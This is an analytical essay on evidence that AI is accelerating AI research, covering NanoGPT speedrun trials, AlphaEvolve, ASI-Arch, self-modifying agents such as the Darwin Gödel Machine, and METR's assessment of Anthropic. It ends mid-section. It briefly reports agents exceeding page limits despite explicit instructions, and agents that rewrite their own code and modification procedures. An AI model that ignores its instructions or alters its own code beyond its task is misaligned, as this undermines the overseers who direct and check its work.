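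The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from these two models. He particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have rejected some changes as too brittle, such as freezing part of the model when the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. After removing such changes, about 0.9% remains of Opus 4.8's gain and 0.5% of GPT-5.5's.

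METR started the main trial from a recent record to prevent the models from relying on memory. In earlier runs from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 had written that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". When METR asked the models in the main trial about records after 78, none showed any knowledge of them. A disadvantage of starting late was that earlier AI contributions had already used up some of the gains that agents find easily.

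The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the trial did not include the newest models. Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models and research tools, has tested some of those models on another track of the contest. Contestants on that track try to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps and can change only the optimizer and related settings.

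In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* described about 10,000 runs by two coding agents. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. It drew on ideas that people had published during the trial, and staff intervened about 100 times. When Prime Intellect required the agents to come up with new ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline.

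Three months later, the human record was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models, which started from a baseline of 3,290 steps and had no internet access. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

METR's results may therefore understate what current agents can do. Prime Intellect found that the stronger models tried much the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them more carefully. They repeated experiments with borderline results, returned to ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe and removed changes that no longer helped. None of them invented a fundamentally new method. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one.

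### Records set by AI

By April 2026, the main contest's official history listed four records credited to AI agents, each with a human partner. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate in originality, much like recent human records. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a mistake people had missed for months. But METR could not tell how much help the agents had received or how many attempts had failed.

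In June 2026 the company Recursive announced a faster recipe. According to Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs and checks the experiment, and uses the result to choose what to try next. BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results* reports that the system cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, while Wang (2026) gives the new time as 77.34 seconds. At METR's rate, a person would take about 45 hours to achieve this gain of just under 3%.

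Recursive also entered a task based on autoresearch, a 2026 project by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy. In autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and keeps the changes that improve the result within a fixed budget. The score is the number of bits the trained model uses to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. A community effort had reached 0.9372, and Recursive's system reached 0.9109. Both tasks give an agent an exact score within minutes, much sooner than in most AI research.

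### Seven years of progress on one model

The contest covers only part of the improvement since GPT-2. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the time to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. METR attributes an estimate of 707 to Parker Whitfill, who compared training times on the same hardware. The contest contributed a factor of 31 up to March 2026, which leaves a factor of about 23 for the five years before it.

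On these figures, training became a little less than twice as fast each year before the contest and about six times as fast each year during it. This is weak evidence that research sped up, because the early records mostly came from updating a neglected recipe with ideas that already existed.

Much of the 700-fold gain also came from making chips calculate faster, for example by storing numbers less precisely. The calculation required fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. Faster calculation accounts for the remaining factor of about 17 to 26, and these gains run out as the code approaches the chip's full capacity.

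The fixed target lets researchers compare the returns to effort over time, but a model that reaches a loss of 3.28 sooner is no more capable than one that reaches it later. Contestants also don't have to decide which abilities a new model should have or find the data to teach them. Muon's success shows that some speedrun ideas carry over to larger models. But the maintainer expected the agents' adjustments to be less useful elsewhere, and contestants working with such a small model can miss ideas that help mainly at large scale.

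### Signs of acceleration elsewhere

If AI were already greatly speeding up this kind of research, public records in other fields might show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven series of improvements in algorithms, including those for the speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and text-compression programs. None showed a clear acceleration. Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength since 2013, and no AI system has received credit for any of that gain.

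The search for software security flaws looked very different. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI systems found at least 18 of the 39. METR suggests that people may have spent more on using AI to find flaws, or that current models may be better at it.

It is hard to tell how much AI has contributed to the speedrun. METR counted five AI contributions by August 2026, which together made up a fairly small share of the progress. But records became more regular from September 2025, and some contestants may have used AI without saying so. If they did, METR's price for human work would already include some AI help.

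AI companies may also be finding improvements that they keep secret. They have announced some gains from their own tools, including AlphaEvolve, but outsiders can't tell from public records how many others there are. Anthropic has deliberately made the public version of Fable 5 less effective at work on frontier language models, so outsiders may not get its full benefit in such research.

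## AlphaEvolve and other systems that improve AI code and architectures

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It is one of the few AI systems with a published figure for how much it helped to train its own successors. It improves a program by having language models suggest changes and keeping those that do well on an automatic test. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and first results.

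### How AlphaEvolve works

An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator. The evaluator is code that runs any version of the program and gives it one or more scores, such as its running time.

In each round, AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database and puts it in a prompt with some other good programs as examples, along with all their scores. A language model replies with edits to the program. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator and stores promising new programs with their scores for use in later rounds. The database keeps a varied set of programs as well as the highest scorers, because a search that only builds on the current best program can stop finding improvements.

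The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to make fewer, better ones. It can run easy tests first to reject bad candidates using little compute. A search takes thousands of suggestions, whereas FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, needed millions.

Novikov and colleagues also found that the search did worse when every prompt started from the original program, or when it used only a small model. A stronger Gemini model should therefore make AlphaEvolve more effective at improving Gemini.

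### What it saved at Google

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster kernel, a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a chip. This one multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. It cuts each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks good sizes, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on Google's own chips. Engineers used half of the matrix shapes for the search and the other half to test the result. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had written, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

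AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job, even if much of its processor is idle. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of each, the score is −3. If it would take 80% of the processor and 20% of the memory, the score is −5.25. The rule therefore prefers machines on which the job would use up both at a similar rate. Google measured the effect after introducing the rule everywhere, and found that it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Those resources also serve search, email and everything else Google runs, so only some of the gain goes to AI.

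In another test, AlphaEvolve sped up one configuration of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention calculation, by 32%. This makes a trained model cheaper to run. Google has also used AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips.

### How many such gains a loop would need

Making a kernel 23% faster cuts the time spent in it by about 19% (1 − 1/1.23). If this saves 1% of total training time, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of that total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%.

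Making training g times as efficient takes n successive savings of 1%, where 0.99ⁿ = 1/g, so n = ln g / 0.01005. The table shows n for the estimates of yearly algorithmic progress from earlier sections.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | 1% savings needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, language-model training | 2.8-fold | 103 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 3-fold | 109 |
| Anson Ho, all stages of training | 10-fold | 229 |

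At the middle rate, the saving AlphaEvolve found equals a little over three days of existing progress, so it would have to find one this size every three to four days to match that progress.

AlphaEvolve would also run out of improvements to find. If it made every part of the training code 23% faster, training as a whole would be 23% faster, which ordinary progress achieves in about ten weeks. It could then work on the same code again, but with less room for improvement each time. About 70 successive savings of 1% would double the speed, and code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't get more than twice as fast. To match the usual rate of progress year after year, the system would have to find better training methods as well as faster code for the existing ones.

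The saving in labour may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering work, though Google DeepMind (2025) put the engineering time at weeks when it announced the system. Either way, engineers can now optimise code that was previously not worth their time. But people still have to decide what to optimise and how to score it, which can be slow. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

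Novikov and colleagues call the gains from the feedback loop "moderate" and estimate that improvements take months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

### Wider use since 2025

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days, the system had found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It had also cut unnecessary writes to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Google DeepMind did not update the 1% figure for the saving in Gemini's training time, so there is no public evidence on whether such savings have accumulated.

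Some customers have reported much larger gains in training speed. According to Google DeepMind, the chemistry-software company Schrödinger sped up training of its models of the forces between atoms roughly fourfold. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, which is equivalent to about 70 successive 1% cuts in training time. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that this took three weeks and nearly 6,000 candidate programs. Both figures come from marketing material, and the customers' code had probably received much less expert attention than Gemini's. The early records in the NanoGPT speedrun came quickly for a similar reason.

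*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. Companies can therefore run this kind of search without Google's software, but they still need good evaluators and the chips to run them.

### Automated architecture search

Better architectures, meaning the overall designs of networks, could produce larger gains than faster kernels. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of past progress, the change from LSTMs to transformers produced the largest single gain. Earlier automated searches chose among designs that people had specified in advance. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead had language models write new designs as code.

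The ASI-Arch system searched for better forms of linear attention. In a standard transformer, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. With linear attention, the computation only doubles, but the model may lose some ability. One part of ASI-Arch proposes a design and writes the code, another trains and tests the resulting model, and a third analyses the results to guide the next proposal. The baseline was DeltaNet, a linear-attention design by human researchers.

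| Model size | Training text | Designs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million parameters | 1 billion tokens | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| 340 million | 1 billion tokens | about 150 | 105 counted as state of the art |
| 1.3 billion | 15 billion tokens | 5 | best design 0.97 points above DeltaNet |

The whole project took about 20,000 hours of chip time. Xu and colleagues point out that 0.97 points is nearly three times the advantage that Mamba2, a strong human design, has over DeltaNet. But the average covers eight tests that the system had used during its search and six that it had not, and the claim is considerably weaker when the two groups are separated.

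| Gain over DeltaNet, in percentage points | Tests used in the search | New tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | +0.71 | −0.13 | +0.34 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | +1.52 | +0.25 | +0.97 |
| Average of the five finalists | +0.77 | +0.29 | +0.56 |

On the new tests, the best design keeps only a sixth of its advantage, as we would expect if part of the gain came from picking the winners among many designs on the same tests. Scores on single tests also vary a lot. Gated DeltaNet, a close relative of the baseline, scores 6.6 points below the baseline on one set of yes-or-no questions, enough to move the overall average by almost half a point. The new designs are probably slightly better than DeltaNet, but there is only weak evidence that they are three times as large an advance as Mamba2.

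Xu and colleagues also report that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments. They take this as a sign that more computing power reliably produces more discoveries. But each of the 105 designs only had to beat existing designs, so the count could keep rising even if later discoveries were no better than earlier ones. About half of the ideas in the designs came from human papers, according to a language model that classified them.

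The ASI-Arch paper was originally titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, and *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) cites it under that name. The title refers to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go. ASI-Arch has found small improvements to small models, and it is unclear whether they would carry over to frontier-sized models.

No company has publicly confirmed using a machine-found architecture as the basis of a frontier model. Google DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with advances in "neural network building blocks" but does not name them or connect them to Gemini. Companies rarely publish the designs of their best models, so they may be using some machine-found parts without saying so.

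### Agents that rewrite their own code

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which changes other programs, some agents change their own code. In the 2000s, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

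The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent. The agent examines its failures on a programming benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system chooses the next agents to modify. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20%, and 30.7% on the Polyglot benchmark, up from 14.2%. Its new features included better editing tools and a way to review its own work.

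Some of this improvement was catch-up, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave the first agent only two basic tools. A version in which the original agent made all the changes did worse, so self-modification did help. But the system improved only its scaffold, not the language model inside the agent, and Ord considers scaffold improvements alone very unlikely to lead to takeoff.

The rules for choosing which agents to modify were also fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the agent can also change the procedure it uses to modify itself.

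### Research that no quick test can score

AlphaEvolve, ASI-Arch and the Darwin Gödel Machine all depend on tests that can rank thousands of candidates, but many research questions have no such test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a "shadow evaluation", in which they gave AI agents the main questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. The agents could not have seen the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

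Researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how the "personas" of language models are structured and how to control them. The other covered how a model that makes predictions from tables can detect that new data differ from data it has already processed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It had $3,000 in credits for using the model, further credits for chips, and web access.

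The graders rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the experiments poorly justified, the writing hard to follow and the conclusions unsupported. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals that did not work and concluded that no useful signal existed. The grader called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The agents handled the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software around the model. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty chip environments and wrote up the results. The graders found the initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents had trouble testing them. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data.

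Neither agent started over, although each had more than half of its credits left at the end. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, despite explicit instructions.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold (the software around the model). This agent improved on the earlier one by finding a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced a paper with no new contribution. The failure was therefore not limited to one model or scaffold.

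The evidence covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. No human researcher attempted the same task in six days, so the comparison is with papers that took months and far more chip time. The unused credits make a lack of resources a less likely explanation for the result, but a good researcher might also fail to produce a top conference paper in a week.

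Other agents have done better than people on scored research tasks, including the experiment-design test by Jaffe and Sherburn. On such tasks, an agent can see from the score that an approach isn't working. In the shadow evaluation, the agent had to judge for itself whether the idea had failed or only the experiment.

### Machine-written papers that passed review

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review, which seems to contradict these results. Kirgis and colleagues discuss two examples from 2025. The company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a conference workshop whose reviewers did not know which papers were machine-written. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main conference of ACL, a leading language-research organisation.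 People had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Workshops usually have a lower standard than main conferences. The AI Scientist could also choose its own topic within the workshop's scope, so it could look for a question it was able to answer, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluation had to answer someone else's question.

Peer review is also partly random. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a mediocre paper has a one-in-four chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 58% with three submissions and 94% with ten. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, but companies can submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

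AI reviewers could eventually provide the missing score for open-ended research. If they can tell good papers from bad ones, developers could train agents to write papers that the reviewers rate highly. Kirgis and colleagues consider this possible, but their experiment can't show whether the reviewers are accurate. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right each time. One of the outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

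It is also uncertain how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that frontier companies might make most of their gains by improving well-defined scores. In Tadepalli's fixed-proportions case, if half of the work still needed human judgement, the speedup would be at most a factor of two, however fast AI did the rest.

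## Anthropic in 2026: an outside measurement of AI speeding up AI research

The best public evidence on how fast a whole company is improving its AI models concerns Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version of METR's findings.

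### Anthropic's own figures

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

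In September the company published a measure closer to research itself. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. The share had been under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, based on only a few months of ratings, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to doing all of it by the end of that year.

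Neither share translates directly into speed. Suppose engineers used to spend 40% of their time writing code, and Claude now writes 80% of it without taking up any of their time. This frees 32% of the working day, so the same people get through their work about 1.5 times as fast (1/0.68). If Claude led 26% of all research tasks and finished them instantly, research would run about 1.35 times as fast, assuming the tasks are complements. The real gain could be smaller because people have to check Claude's work, or larger if Claude does useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

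Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what the eightfold increase in code implies for research. If coding became instantaneous, a researcher who now spends half the day on it could do twice as much other work. If code is useful only in fixed proportion to that other work, the researcher would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means either that much of the new code is worth little, or that researchers can replace other kinds of work with code, for example by running an experiment where they would once have argued about the likely result. Kwa relies on a simple model that some of his METR colleagues reject.

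Staff surveys are no more reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

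### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, staff numbers, training compute, and spending on AI agents over time. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring AI R&D acceleration often met with the METR staff.

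METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, and occasionally did. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR worked from scores, records and interviews.

Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate which of them depended on redacted material. It warned that, because of the redactions, readers have to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

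Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled, compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The conclusion surprised METR's staff, who had expected ideas to get harder to find and progress to depend on growing computing power. METR therefore reasoned that a marked acceleration would require a remarkable increase in some other input.

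### How METR measured the pace

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. This matters because a model can help with research for months before the public sees it, if the public ever does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models in the data by codename. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October.

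These models are relevant to a disagreement about what happened in 2026. Anthropic's earlier technical reports suggested that one exceptional model, Mythos Preview, produced a single jump in ability. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times but found no sustained doubling. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) describes METR's newer evidence as a way to test whether the change extended beyond one model.

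An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on the index. They might keep that pace but gain 7 extra points from a single breakthrough after six months, or their pace might rise to 19 points a year and stay there.

| Months since the change | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained with a single jump | 2.5 | 12 | 14.5 | 17 | 27 |
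| Points gained with a lasting speed-up | 4.8 | 9.5 | 14.3 | 19 | 38 |

With a handful of models and some error in every score, the two versions are hard to tell apart during the first year. After two years they differ by 11 points. Models 2 to 4 are relevant evidence because they extend Anthropic's record past Mythos Preview, and they made a lasting change look more plausible. But only a few more months have passed, and it would take another year of models to separate the two versions clearly. The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had put the speed-up at 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes its higher figure to the unreleased models it included.

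The 1.9 is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Combining many benchmarks into one index also requires an assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

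When METR included models from all developers, it got a speed-up of only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier models may have been scored too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A slow baseline period would also exaggerate the acceleration, and METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. In the invented example, a company that now gains 19 points a year has sped up 1.9 times if its normal pace was 10 points, but only 1.4 times if its normal pace was 13.5 and it had been through a slow period. A chart of one company's progress may not show whether it is catching up with competitors or growing faster than its normal pace.

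METR says it may also have underestimated the pace of progress. Some of Anthropic's growth rates had risen further just before the assessment ended, and gains on AECI have sometimes understated how much models improved in practice. However, AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may improve faster on these than on the open-ended questions that the agents failed to answer in the shadow evaluation. METR therefore limits its conclusion about a doubled pace to well-specified tasks.

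### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs kept growing, but no faster than before. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain.

The percentage is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, the increase is 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. The progress multiplier, which is progress with AI help divided by progress without it, is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives a multiplier of about 1.2 if the true acceleration was 1.3, and about 2.1 if it was 3.

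For late 2025, by contrast, METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. The argument is convincing for a single breakthrough, whose effect on the growth rate should fade, but weaker for hiring, which can continue for years. METR saw Anthropic's staff numbers and presumably took them into account, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

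Rapid growth in Anthropic's experiment compute could also have sped up progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but companies spend most of their research computing budget on things other than final training runs. METR studied experiment compute as a possible bottleneck, but its published summary doesn't settle whether growth in experiment compute accelerated.

The most dramatic figures come from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat program, in which employees voted with emoji. In October, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and the poll measured each person's own work. Faster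 individual work may not speed up research equally, since a researcher who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon still has to wait for them to run, and they may all fail.

### From a doubled pace back to the researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless finds a gain of about this size plausible. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. She starts from the doubled pace and infers how much faster researchers must have become.

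Progress comes from better software and from larger training runs. Suppose each used to contribute 0.5 to a total pace of 1. If the pace has risen to 2 and larger training runs still contribute 0.5, software must now contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If software used to contribute two thirds of the pace, it must now contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra allows for some uncertainty in METR's result and uses a range of 2 to 3.

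Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that σ is 1 and that the two have equal weight, so research effort is √(K · L). If experiment compute has grown no faster than before, labour has to rise 4 to 9 times, the square of the speed-up in software.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI contributed much, Anthropic made up for this by hiring people and buying chips. To keep finding improvements three times as fast, it now has to increase its research effort much faster than before, and it can't hire people quickly enough. AI therefore has to contribute more every month to maintain that pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, the necessary gain in labour is perhaps tenfold.

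She acknowledges that much more or much less is plausible, and the weight on labour by itself makes a large difference. The table uses her formula without the final adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up in software progress | Labour weight 0.3 | Labour weight 0.5 | Labour weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 times | 21 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 3 times | 39 | 9 | 4.8 |

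The agreement between Cotra's tenfold gain and the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls is weaker support than it first appears, because other reasonable weights would have given a threefold or 39-fold gain. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration, which is the part of METR's findings that readers are least able to check.

If METR is right about the cause, though, the result bears on the debate about σ. In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour could at most double research effort, so AI assistance could not have tripled the rate of software progress. Either σ is higher, or compute weighs less than labour, or Anthropic's experiments also benefited from something besides faster researchers.

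Cotra compares a tenfold gain in labour to putting researchers in a bubble where they experience ten days for each day outside. They think, read and type ten times as fast, without the meetings and duplicated work that come with a staff ten times the size. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic the same speed-up.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace could be a one-off gain, which would appear on AECI as a steeper but still straight line. The doubling also doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic has been adding staff and chips throughout.

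In the earlier split, software contributes 1.5 and compute 0.5, for a total pace of 2. If Anthropic's stock of chips stopped growing, the compute contribution would eventually disappear and the pace would fall to 1.5, which is still faster than the old pace of 1. But the company would also have to find further software improvements without any growth in experiment compute. If better models helped enough to overcome this, the 1.5 would rise. Otherwise it would gradually fall, which would show that the acceleration had depended on a growing supply of chips.

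Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) splits this loop into three links: how much extra research labour a more capable model provides, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much more capable that effort makes the next model. His estimate for the first link rose the most. Two years' worth of ordinary progress on the index seems to have produced far more useful labour than he had expected.

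Davidson changed his mind only slightly about how much labour adds to research effort. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra researchers add almost nothing unless the supply of chips also grows faster. He finds it more plausible that computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Anthropic's speed-up has only just reached a factor of two, which is too small to test that cap.

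Anthropic's training runs kept growing throughout, so it also has not tested how much progress it would lose without the scale-dependent algorithms that account for most of the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

Davidson also thinks the remaining link, from research effort to better models, looks a bit stronger than before. If AI did not cause the acceleration, and hiring and experiment compute did not speed up either, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which would also strengthen the loop. Doubts about AI's share of the acceleration therefore only partly reduce the significance of METR's findings. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way."

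METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it has little confidence in its current view. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of several bottlenecks. For now, the finding is best read as an absence of obvious obstacles over one year, while new chips are still arriving.

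Cotra's tenfold gain in labour can be roughly compared with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 15% more research effort per index point, which compounds to a tenfold gain in research effort over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. By Cotra's formula, ten times the labour with unchanged compute raises research effort only 3.2-fold (√10), or about 7.5% per point. Anthropic's unreleased models have gained further points since Opus 4.8, which lowers the per-point figure further.

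On these numbers, the loop is about half as strong as it would need to be to reach the threshold, but that result depends on the inputs. With Anson Ho's higher estimate of efficiency growth, the threshold is only about 7%, and the loop is already close to it. Averages also hide recent changes. If staff did become twice as productive between Mythos 5 and the October model, the latest points raised productivity much more than the early ones did.

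In September, the technologist and author Ramez Naam had argued for a much larger shortfall. He wrote in "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an explosion. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI's models had stayed flat in their scores on real research tasks, even as scores on other benchmarks rose.

The November data resolve some of this. They are the best evidence so far that one leading company's pace has changed, and that the change did not end with Mythos Preview. They also weaken the Opus 5.5 system card's finding of no sustained doubling, because the card came out before METR could add the newest internal models. But Naam's claim is about an explosion, which would be far more than a sustained doubling. AECI also doesn't measure the messy research tasks on which he saw no improvement. My rough figure of half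 the required strength is less pessimistic than his, but it rests on self-reports and a formula that Cotra chose for its simplicity.

Other readers drew stronger conclusions. Cotra argues that if the speed-up feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and thezvi thinks, by similar reasoning, that fully automated research may be less than a year away. Several forecasters shortened their timelines after the report. These extrapolations assume that the next doubling of the pace will come more easily than the last, but one year of data from a company with growing resources can't establish that.

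### Anthropic's own threshold

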